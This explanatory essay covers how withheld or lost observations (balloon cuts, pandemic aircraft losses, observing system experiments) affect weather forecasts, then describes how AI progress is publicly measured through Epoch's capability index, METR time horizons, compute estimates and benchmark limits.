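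Observations from as far back as the 1940s contain useful information. *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022* reports that ERA5 used 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 25 million a day by 2022. Despite the small early number, it describes ERA5's weather maps for the Northern Hemisphere as generally reliable from the early 1940s. The early maps for the Southern Hemisphere are "mainly statistical", meaning that they show plausible weather rather than the weather of a particular day.

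NCEP's rerun used many reports that its forecasters in the 1950s had received too late or not at all. The National Center for Atmospheric Research supplied nearly all of the rerun's observations from its own collection, which included Soviet and US military records. Kistler and colleagues note that in the early years the US weather service's communications were too weak to capture enough of the world's reports as they came in. Some of the 48 hours credited to the newer system therefore came from these extra observations, not from better models and computers.

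Poor handling wasted other reports. In January 1973 the code for balloon reports changed, and the number of isolated height errors that the rerun's software corrected rose from about 200 a month to more than 3,000. The forecasts NCEP issued at the time got worse that year and took three years to recover, but forecasts for 1973 improved in the rerun, which had modern error-checking.

For 27 months starting in August 1989, NCEP's archive lacked part of the detailed wind data from balloons everywhere except North America and China. ECMWF's archive had the missing data but lacked the reports from North America and China. Kistler and colleagues found the gap only when they compared the two archives, and they never established the cause.

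### Why the reruns can't isolate the value of sharing

These studies varied the amount and kind of data, but none removed data according to who supplied it, such as every report the United States received from abroad. The southern jump of 1978–79 is strong evidence for the value of measuring the southern hemisphere but weaker evidence for the value of sharing, because the new temperature soundings came from American satellites and the United States could have used them without any exchange. Other data behind the improvement depended more on cooperation, including winds from European and Japanese satellites and reports from buoys and commercial aircraft. A rerun that kept only data from one country's own instruments would test the value of sharing more directly.

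Shared data also contributed to the improvement credited to better systems. Researchers find faults in a model by comparing its forecasts with observations from around the world, and they use the same comparisons to decide how much weight each kind of report should get. The 1995 system therefore processes reports from 1958 using what researchers learned from nearly four decades of later observations. ERA5 itself needed a correction of this kind because its temperatures in the lower stratosphere were too low for 2000–2006. ECMWF changed the settings and reran those years, and radiosonde readings provided a check on the new version. Faster computers would have improved forecasts without any exchange of data, but nobody has measured how much of the 48 hours came from computing power and how much from what researchers learned by comparing forecasts with observations.

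## What happens to forecasts when observations are withheld or lost

Meteorologists can compare observing networks that existed decades apart by rerunning forecasts from old observations. To measure how much one part of today's network improves forecasts, a centre can make the same forecasts twice, once with all the observations and once without that part's. Budget cuts and a pandemic have also removed observations, so meteorologists can check whether the forecasts issued at the time got worse.

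### How an observing system experiment works

Meteorologists test how much one kind of observation contributes to forecasts by running an observing system experiment. They first run the forecasting system over a past period of a few months with all the observations included. This run is the control. They then run the system over the same period with one kind of observation withheld, such as all aircraft reports, and check both sets of forecasts against the same record of what the weather did. If five-day forecasts have a typical error of 50 m in the control and 53 m without the aircraft reports, withholding the reports increased the error by 6%.

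Researchers have to withhold the aircraft reports from every analysis in the period, because each analysis builds on a short forecast that still contains information from previous days' reports. This information fades over several days, and researchers leave those days out of the results.

Like Bengtsson and colleagues, researchers often check both runs against an analysis that used all the data, such as the centre's operational one. For short forecasts, this makes the control look better than it is, because the control and the operational analysis use the same observations and so share some errors. The problem is smaller from about day two.

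### A statistic that divides the credit

Each experiment requires months of new analyses and forecasts, so centres also calculate a statistic that needs less computing, forecast sensitivity to observation impact (FSOI). The calculation works backwards through the model's equations to estimate how much each observation reduced the forecast error. One calculation covers every observation used in the forecast, without withholding any. ECMWF calculates FSOI for 24-hour forecasts and combines the errors in wind, temperature and pressure into one number, measured as energy.

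In 2019, satellites accounted for about 74% of the total at ECMWF. Aircraft accounted for 13%, according to ECMWF's *Drop in aircraft observations could have impact on weather forecasts* (2020), compared with about 8% at the Met Office and 9% at the US Navy's forecasting centre. The shares differ because each centre selects and weights observations differently.

A share of 13% doesn't mean that forecasts would get 13% worse without aircraft. Suppose a short forecast and two instruments each estimate the same temperature, with independent errors of about 1 degree. The best combination of n such estimates has an error variance of 1/n, so the variance is 1 for the forecast alone, 1/2 with one instrument and 1/3 with both. Together the instruments remove 2/3 of the variance, and FSOI would attribute 1/3 to each. But withholding one raises the variance by only 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2, because the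 other partly makes up for it. Withholding both raises it by 2/3, four times as much.

This overlap between observations is called redundancy. Because of it, researchers can't add up the results of separate experiments to find the value of the whole network. FSOI covers only the first day and misses how an observation helps later analyses. It is useful for seeing which observations are contributing now, but an experiment is a better guide to what a centre would lose without them.

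### Four kinds of data withheld from two models

In *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF compared how withholding observations affects forecasts from the centre's physics-based model and its machine-learned model, AIFS. They believe this is the first systematic comparison to cover several kinds of observation. The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023, with a ten-day forecast every 12 hours. Each of four runs withheld one set of data: all non-satellite observations except ground-based radar; all satellite microwave measurements; all satellite infrared measurements; or all radio occultation data. Microwave instruments can measure through cloud, while infrared instruments can't but give more vertical detail.

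Both models started from the same analyses, which the physics-based system produced, so any difference between their losses came from how each model responded to a worse starting point.

| Data withheld | Where forecasts suffered | AIFS compared with the physics-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-satellite observations | Largest loss of the four in the northern hemisphere, in both models | Larger losses, about double in the tropics |
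| Microwave | Largest loss of the four in the southern hemisphere, in both models | Larger losses, about double in the tropics |
| Infrared | Smaller losses, clearest in the southern hemisphere | Larger losses, about double in the tropics |
| Radio occultation | Smaller losses, clearest in the southern hemisphere; large ones in the tropical stratosphere for the physics-based model | Similar in the lower atmosphere, much smaller in the stratosphere |

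The pattern reflects the coverage of observations, which come mainly from satellites over the southern oceans. Bormann and others got much the same results from similar experiments with the physics-based model seven years earlier, except that radio occultation has since become more valuable as the number of observations has grown.

The losses were small for such drastic cuts. Withholding every balloon, aircraft, ship, buoy and weather station shortened AIFS's range by about six hours at day five in the northern hemisphere. Withholding all microwave data reduced it by about the same amount in the southern hemisphere. When Bengtsson and colleagues imitated older networks, northern forecasts for the winter of 1990/91 lost about 24 hours with only satellite data and surface pressure readings, and the AIFS test had withheld even the pressure readings. The forecasting systems were different, so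 the figures aren't strictly comparable, but satellite data can evidently make up for missing balloons and aircraft much better than before.

### Why the machine-learned model lost more

With all the data, AIFS was ahead of the physics-based model at day five by about half a day in the northern hemisphere, a day in the southern hemisphere and a day and a half in the tropics. After losing six hours, it would still have been about six hours ahead in the north and 18 hours ahead in the south. The leads with all the data are larger than the third of a day that Haiden and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Bormann and colleagues ran the physics-based model on a 27 km grid, three times as coarse as the operational one, to save computing time.

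One reason AIFS lost more is that it adds less error of its own. Suppose errors in the starting state contribute 40 m to the five-day error of both models, and faults in the models add 30 m to the physics-based forecast but only 10 m to the AIFS forecast. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the totals are 50 m and 41 m. If withholding data raises the starting contribution from 40 m to 44 m in both, the totals become 53 m and 45 m, an increase of 6.5% for the physics-based model and 9.4% for AIFS. In this example, AIFS is still more accurate without the data than the physics-based model is with them.

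The other reason is that a machine-learned model can do badly when its input differs from what it learned from. When ECMWF was preparing its 2026 system upgrade, the new analyses were more accurate, but AIFS at first made significantly worse forecasts from them, and ECMWF had to train it further on the new analyses. Withholding non-satellite observations also changed the analyses, lowering average sea-level pressure by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes and average temperature in the lower tropical atmosphere by more than 0.4 °C in places. Withholding satellite data usually changed average temperatures in the lower atmosphere by less than 0.2 °C.

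Bormann and colleagues think the unfamiliar input may be the main reason, especially where the analyses changed most. But it can't be the only reason, because the analyses changed in both seasons and AIFS lost more in June to August. That was also when it had its largest lead over the physics-based model, which fits the explanation based on smaller model errors. Training AIFS further on the degraded analyses would help separate the two explanations, because the input would no longer be unfamiliar but the starting state would still be poorer.

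Unfamiliar input is a more serious problem for the models that ECMWF is developing to forecast directly from observations. When researchers withheld data from a very early version, its losses were up to 100 times those of the physics-based model. Training these models on examples with missing data may make them less fragile, but nobody has yet confirmed this.

### Russia halves its balloon launches

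In early January 2015, ECMWF's automated monitoring began to flag missing reports from Russian radiosondes. To save money, Russia had cut launches at its stations from two a day to one. Some stations, mostly in the far east, dropped the midnight UTC launch, and others dropped the one at noon. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) reports that Russia then had 111 of the world's 800 or so active balloon stations, more than any other country.

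ECMWF quickly ran an experiment to measure the effect. It took observations from the previous winter, when Russia was still launching twice a day, and deleted the reports that the new schedule would have eliminated at each station. Without those reports, errors in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height over Russia were 4–10% larger. The added error was mostly over Russia on the first day, then moved east with the weather, reaching the North Pacific by the second day and affecting forecasts of the jet stream around the hemisphere by the fifth.

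Across the northern hemisphere, the loss was equivalent to about half a year of progress in forecasting. If forecasts gain a day of range per decade, that is a little over an hour. Russia's savings made forecasts worse for every country in the hemisphere, including those that had spent money on improving them.

Russian balloons mattered this much because there was little to replace them. Few aircraft report temperatures and winds while climbing from or descending to Russian airports. Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere are also less reliable over snow, because the radiation satellites detect depends partly on the temperature and properties of the ground, which are hard to estimate there. Removing the balloon data therefore harmed forecasts more in winter than in the April to June period that ECMWF also tested. The Russian instruments were somewhat less accurate for temperature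 and humidity than others at similar latitudes, but their readings still improved forecasts considerably.

ECMWF and WMO protested to the Russian weather service, and ECMWF presented its results. In April 2015 Russia went back to two launches a day. The timing suggests that the protest helped, but Ingleby and colleagues do not explain how Russia made the decision. Neither organization could have forced Russia to restore the launches, since WMO had not yet set a global minimum.

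Smaller cuts elsewhere drew less attention. Mexico, with 13 stations, cut from mostly two balloon launches a day to one over the following winter. About half of Brazil's 40 stations did the same in early 2016, then mostly recovered that July. Nauru and Manus Island, in the tropical western Pacific, stopped launching in 2013 and 2014. Ingleby and colleagues say the effect of losing a few stations is much harder to assess, although they consider remote islands especially valuable. An island balloon may provide the only direct measurements for hundreds of kilometres, and forecasting centres also use them to correct biases in the surrounding satellite data.

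### Aircraft reports in the pandemic

Airliners measure wind and temperature for their own use, and some send these readings to weather services. ECMWF used about 600,000 of these reports a day in February 2020. By the second half of April, after the COVID-19 pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, it was using just under 150,000 a day.

ECMWF had already withheld all aircraft data in an experiment on forecasts from early 2019. Measured against radiosonde observations, errors in 12-hour forecasts at cruising altitude in the northern hemisphere grew by 12% for wind and more than 9% for temperature. Some of the loss of accuracy was still detectable after seven days. The increase in error was much smaller near the ground, at up to 3% for surface pressure.

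Chen (2020), in *COVID‐19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast*, reported much more alarming results after comparing US global forecasts for March to May 2020 with the average for the same months of 2017 to 2019. Surface temperature forecasts were up to 2 °C less accurate over Greenland and Siberia, and accuracy fell more in longer-range forecasts. Forecasts for February 2020, before most flights stopped, had been better than in earlier Februaries, so Chen attributed the change to the loss of aircraft observations. Rainfall forecasts did not worsen significantly, and western Europe, which has a dense network of weather stations, was hardly affected.

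The comparison has several problems. Some springs are harder to predict than others, and accurate forecasts in February don't show how predictable March to May will be. The US centre had also made a major change to its model in June 2019, so the forecasts for 2020 came from a different system. The pattern also doesn't match a loss of aircraft data. In ECMWF's experiment, forecasts lost the most accuracy at cruising altitude in the first day, whereas Chen looked mainly at the surface and found a loss of accuracy that grew over a week. Some of Chen's largest temperature errors were near the South Pole, where very few airliners fly.

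Eight forecasting centres' scores for spring 2020 stayed within the range of previous springs. Errors in ECMWF's one-day wind forecasts at cruising altitude, where the effect should have been easiest to see, did not jump in March. One reason is that a quarter of the aircraft reports kept arriving, and these provided more than a quarter of the total benefit, because the first reports from an area improve forecasts more than later ones do. In a separate test with a regional American model, removing 80% of aircraft data degraded forecasts less than 80% as much as removing all of it.

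Other observations also increased around the time aircraft reports declined. ECMWF had begun using wind data from Aeolus, a European research satellite, in January. It added radio occultation data from a new group of satellites in March and from Spire, a company that made its data available during the crisis, in May. Some European stations launched extra balloons. The aircraft share of FSOI at ECMWF fell from 13% to about 4% by April, while the radio occultation share rose from about 4% to over 12% by June. The new data were mostly on temperature and humidity at different heights, so they couldn't fully replace the wind reports from aircraft.

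Although the scores held steady, short-range forecasts would almost certainly have been better with a normal number of flights, particularly at cruising altitude. Forecasting centres were improving in other ways at the time, and part of that improvement offset the loss of aircraft data.

### Why small losses disappear in daily scores

A small loss of accuracy is hard to detect by comparing forecast errors before and after observations are lost. Suppose, as an invented example, that the error of a three-day forecast varies from one forecast to the next by about 20% of its average, because some weather is easier to predict. Weather also persists, so a 90-day season might contain only 30 effectively independent forecasts. The average error for the season is then uncertain by 20%/√30, or 3.7%, and the difference between two seasons is uncertain by √2 times that, or 5.2%. A change has to be about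 twice its uncertainty to be distinguished from chance, so meteorologists would notice a 10% increase in error but not a 2% increase.

In an observing system experiment, the forecasts made with and without the observations cover the same weather, so most of the variation cancels out. If the difference between the two runs varies by only 4% from one forecast to the next, its average over the same season is uncertain by 0.7%, and a loss of 2% is easy to detect. Detecting that loss from ordinary scores would take more than six years of forecasts before the change and another six after it, and the centre would have upgraded its system several times by then.

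This calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that seasons differ only by chance. Some seasons are more predictable than others. The northern summer of 2019 was one of the more predictable ones, possibly because of a persistent pressure pattern over the North Atlantic. So a centre that loses a few balloons can make slightly worse forecasts without seeing any change in its scores.

### The American balloon cuts

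In early 2025, US government staff cuts began to reduce the National Weather Service's balloon launches. The service stopped launching at Kotzebue, Alaska, in late February and reduced or stopped launches at other sites in March. ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* reported announced cuts at 11 sites, about one in nine. Two meteorologists outside the agency, Jeff Masters and Tomer Burg, counted 14 of 83 sites with partial or no launches, although two of those had run out of helium and coastal erosion was hampering a third. On 17 April, the National Weather Service's *Temporary Reduction of Radiosonde Observations, from Selected Sites* (2025) warned that staffing or "operational priorities" might lead to more suspensions.

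ECMWF noticed the change quickly. Florence Rabier, then its director general, put the fall in US balloon data at about 10%, according to The Standard's *US climate cuts hurting global science*. With two launches a day at 83 stations, that is roughly 17 fewer balloons a day, compared with about 110 fewer in Russia in 2015. The United States also has far more aircraft reports than Russia to fill the gaps. On these grounds alone, the effect on global forecasts should have been much smaller than that of Russia's cut, and Mass (2025), an American meteorologist, argued that it would be very small. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society was more worried, and compared the situation to taking bolts out of a steel building when nobody knows how many it can lose (Pillion, 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*).

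Some launches soon resumed. Nebraska Public Media's *Balloon launches return to Omaha NWS Office following national policy change* (2025) reported one such case in April. But by 2026, many offices in the central and western United States had moved their morning launch from 1200 UTC to 1800 UTC, when they had more staff on duty, according to CIMSS's *Using Satellites as Profiling Alternatives When Radiosondes Aren’t Flying*. *Morning Poll*, on the Virginia local news site ARLnow, put the number at more than 25 sites.

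The effect of a six-hour delay depends on the forecasting system. A US model that starts shortly after 7 a.m. in the Midwest can't use data from a balloon launched at midday. ECMWF says its 1200 UTC analysis uses observations from 0900 to 2100 UTC, so it can still include data from a balloon launched at 1800 UTC. The first forecast ECMWF sends out has an earlier cut-off and may miss these data, but later forecasts benefit from them. In January 2026 Rabier's successor, Florian Pappenberger, told AFP that ECMWF had seen "no operational impact" so far from the American cuts, as SpaceDaily reported.

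The dispute sharpened after five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City on 13 April 2026. That afternoon's forecast had predicted no chance of tornadoes, and several balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning (Dineen, 2026, *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*). A tornado watch went out only about 30 minutes before the first tornado. Several meteorologists thought the missing data had probably contributed. The Weather Service replied that its models showed "no evidence of degradation".

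A loss of this size can easily go unnoticed in average model scores, so the absence of a visible decline is weak evidence that nothing was lost. The tornadoes are weak evidence that the cuts hurt forecasts, since forecasters also miss storms when every balloon has flown. Nobody can rerun that morning's forecast with the missing launches, because the measurements don't exist. But a centre could choose an earlier spring with a full set of launches, delete or delay the corresponding ones and compare the forecasts, as ECMWF did for Russia. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for the American cuts, so there is no comparable figure for their effect on forecasts.

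Forecasters also use balloon readings directly to judge whether the air over their area could produce severe storms that afternoon, and global scores don't measure this use. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, considers the evidence about the models mixed but thinks the gaps made morning forecasts harder and reduced many meteorologists' confidence in the models. Greg Mann of the Weather Service's Detroit office told the Leelanau Enterprise that launching at other times did no harm and could sometimes give important insight. Both could be right, because a midday balloon measures the air closer to when afternoon storms form but comes too late for a warning issued that morning.

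In autumn 2026 the Weather Service ordered its offices to return to the standard balloon launch times from 1 November. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* describes this as the schedule from before the 2025 cuts. Gerard checked the maps and found morning reports from almost all of the mainland from that day on. The agency had been rehiring, and Bridge Michigan reported that it hoped to fill 286 positions by September. As far as Gerard knew, Alaska still had serious gaps. Each missing launch there may matter more than one in Kansas did, because Alaska has fewer other observations and its weather moves on towards the rest of North America.

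### Withholding data by country

Bormann and colleagues withheld data by type of instrument, so their results, like those of the reruns, can't isolate the value of sharing. ECMWF's Russian experiment comes closer because it withheld data from a single country, though only half of that country's balloon reports. Neither experiment left a centre with only its own country's observations.

For most countries, the loss in such a test would probably be far greater than any in these experiments. The German weather service, for example, would lose every balloon, ship and aircraft report from other countries. It would also lose nearly all its satellite data, since the microwave measurements in ECMWF's control came from American, European, Chinese and Japanese satellites. Each experiment removed only one kind of data, so the other kinds could compensate for the loss. An end to sharing would remove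 most kinds at once, as in the example with two thermometers, where losing both did four times as much harm as losing one.

The United States would lose less, because its own polar-orbiting satellites measure the whole planet. It would still lose data from other countries' balloons, which help correct the satellite measurements, and from about half of the microwave instruments that ECMWF uses.

Redundancy also makes it easier for a government to justify a cut. If ten equally good and independent estimates go into an analysis, losing one raises the error variance by 11%. When only three are left, losing one raises it by 50%. The first country to save money by launching fewer balloons may therefore do too little damage to detect in forecast scores, but each further cut of the same size does more.

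## What is publicly measured about AI progress

AI-progress forecasting has nothing like the worldwide network of radiosondes, but some measurements are public. Once a company sells access to a model, anyone can pay to run it on a fixed set of tasks and publish the score. Anyone can also buy satellite images of data centers. Trend trackers do both, mostly without needing a company's permission, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

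### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. When MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from history to genetics, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%; random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, as Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

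The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

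In an invented example, three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not taken | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, model A's capability is also 0, because it scored 50%. Model B scored 88% on the same test, or σ(2), so its capability is 2. B scored only 12% on the hard test, or σ(−2), so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C's capability is also 4. Models A and C never took the same test, but they can be compared through B's results on both. Under the equation, C would score 98% on the easy test and A would score 2% on the hard one, so neither test could have measured all three models well.

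Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. By mid-2026 the public index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

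Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained about 6 points a year. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model's score is uncertain by a few points. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149.

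The equation gives each model one number, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index can therefore mislead a forecaster interested in one kind of work, even when the fit is good overall.

### Task length in human working time

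METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete the kind of task that the model succeeds on half of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current version uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

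METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some, it has no reliable time and relies on an expert's estimate. It then gives each task to the model six times, with software tools to work with, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve for the chance of success, which can be written as

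P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in this example is two hours.

This is Epoch's equation in another form, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. Epoch estimates a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures difficulty by timing people. METR's method costs far more, but it gives the result a unit.

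The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The comparison is with people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, because METR's tasks need no background knowledge. The 50% chance of success is an average over different tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

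METR found similar growth in time horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to a set of tasks that the newest models had nearly exhausted.

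The curve above shows why. If the set contains six tasks of about 30 hours and β is 1, a model with a 5-hour horizon should solve 0.9 of them on average, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 1.7, and a model with a 66-hour horizon should solve 4.1. A model that solves two or three could plausibly have any of these horizons. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from around 14 hours to 8 or 20.

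In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tasks would fix this, but Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR extended the range in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities were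 still growing exponentially, but the evidence for this came mainly from work that a computer can check.

Outsiders have tested how much the horizon depends on METR's choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that consistently timing faster or slower people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate.

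The trend could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the longer tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this because METR has not published the necessary data.

### Computing power estimated from outside

Frontier developers need large numbers of specialized chips, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate how much power the chips use from the cooling equipment outside. If they also know which chips are inside, they can estimate the chips' computing power.

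Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses pictures of a site in Inner Mongolia to judge which buildings are running. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but a crane stood over it and no water vapour was visible, so Epoch didn't count it as fully running. By May, some of the fans showed coloured streaks, a sign that they were turning, and cars were parked in front. Another building reached the same stage in August. Epoch combined these signs with company statements and the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips to estimate that the site used 170 megawatts and had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

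ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains this unit. Analysts divide a chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, which is about 2,000 trillion operations a second. The unit accounts for differences in chips' arithmetic speed, but not for their memory or the connections between them, which also affect how fast they can train a model.

In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. The difference is so large that it would remain even if either estimate were far off, but the exact ratio depends on several assumptions. For example, Epoch multiplies each Horinger building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of equipment racks in use across the surrounding district. If the true share were 60%, the Horinger estimate would fall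 by about a fifth.

The method resembles satellite measurement of the atmosphere, in which scientists infer temperature from radiation. Weather services can correct the satellite data with readings from balloons. Epoch can compare its estimates with what companies and local governments announce, but it has no independent measurements from inside the building. Pictures of fans also can't show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers or running experiments, so computing power is a useful measure of what a company could do but only weak evidence of what it has achieved.

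### Who pays for the trackers

Two other trackers are broader but less detailed. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs the same set of benchmarks on new models, often within days of release, and compares their speed and price. Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report that compiles benchmark results and figures on research, investment, laws and public opinion. Most of its data come from other organizations, so it is more useful as a reference than as a source of new measurements.

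| Tracker | Who pays | When it publishes | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work, with Google DeepMind paying for the research behind the index | Continuously | The index's code, scores and method |
| METR | Donations | When an estimate is ready | Analysis code and results, but not all tasks or human data |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers | Soon after each major release | Main scores; customers pay for more detail |
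| Stanford AI Index | Stanford and outside supporters | Once a year | The report and its data |

None of these trackers belongs to a frontier developer, but all have some connection with the industry. Two of the five people who wrote the paper behind Epoch's index worked at Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product to which it has full rights. Anyone can use the open code to repeat the calculation and check whether Gemini's score follows from the data, which is better protection than Epoch's statement. The code doesn't protect against a biased choice of benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch includes in the index, and has access to most of the problems, though Epoch withholds some for testing.

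METR depends on companies for access when it tests a model before release. In its summary of such tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) states that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit its draft. METR approved the final text. It has more freedom with models already on sale, where its policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind. In a separate study of internal company data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

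Money also limits how much the trackers can measure. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to evaluate every important model. After the May update, its time-horizon chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A forecaster who treats the chart as a complete record could conclude that progress has paused when METR just hasn't tested some models.

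### Saturated tests and leaked answers

In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were far beyond the best models of the time, though they thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores give little indication of whether it is difficult or extremely difficult. One of these benchmarks was Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, as well as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking.

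Those three tests can barely measure any further improvement. Combining them with harder tests in an index helps only if harder tests exist and enough models have been run on both. Otherwise, the newest scores rest on little evidence. Mantell and Stewart warn of this problem in the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, where some models' scores come from only a few tests.

A benchmark score can also rise by more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Test questions and their answers may end up in the text a model learns from, which researchers call contamination. Companies can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT, an American university entrance test.

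Epoch used the video game Slay the Spire to check whether a model was relying on what it had read. The game is nearly ten years old, and its strategies appear all over the internet. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Researchers then tested it on the sequel, released in 2026, and it won 35% of games at the hardest difficulty, which is easier than the original's. This good result on a newer game suggests that Astra didn't rely entirely on what it had read, but the two games are too different to show how much that reading helped.

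Keeping the questions secret is a more direct solution. METR runs its private tasks only through services that agree not to store them. But secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Epoch's reviewers looked at eight benchmarks in one round. They approved one, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they had too little information.

Publishing a test question can make the next model's answer to it meaningless, but sending a temperature reading to every country doesn't change the temperature. Weather services therefore don't face this choice when they share data. Their free exchange of observations is a poor model for benchmark questions, though it could still work for benchmark results.

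### A scale without a natural unit

In the example with three models, doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes would produce exactly the same scores, as would adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero point and a step size, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point and step size of a temperature scale are also chosen, but a physical quantity determines what equal steps mean. On Epoch's index, two 10-point steps represent equal differences in capability only if the assumed S-shaped curve is right. Epoch also publishes the benchmark scores that correspond to each index value, which are easier to interpret.

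Ho and colleagues found a rough conversion between their scale and METR's. In minutes, it is

time horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year. The same progress is therefore linear in capability units and exponential in horizon length. A forecaster can't settle whether progress is "steady" or "explosive" without first saying which scale matters and why.

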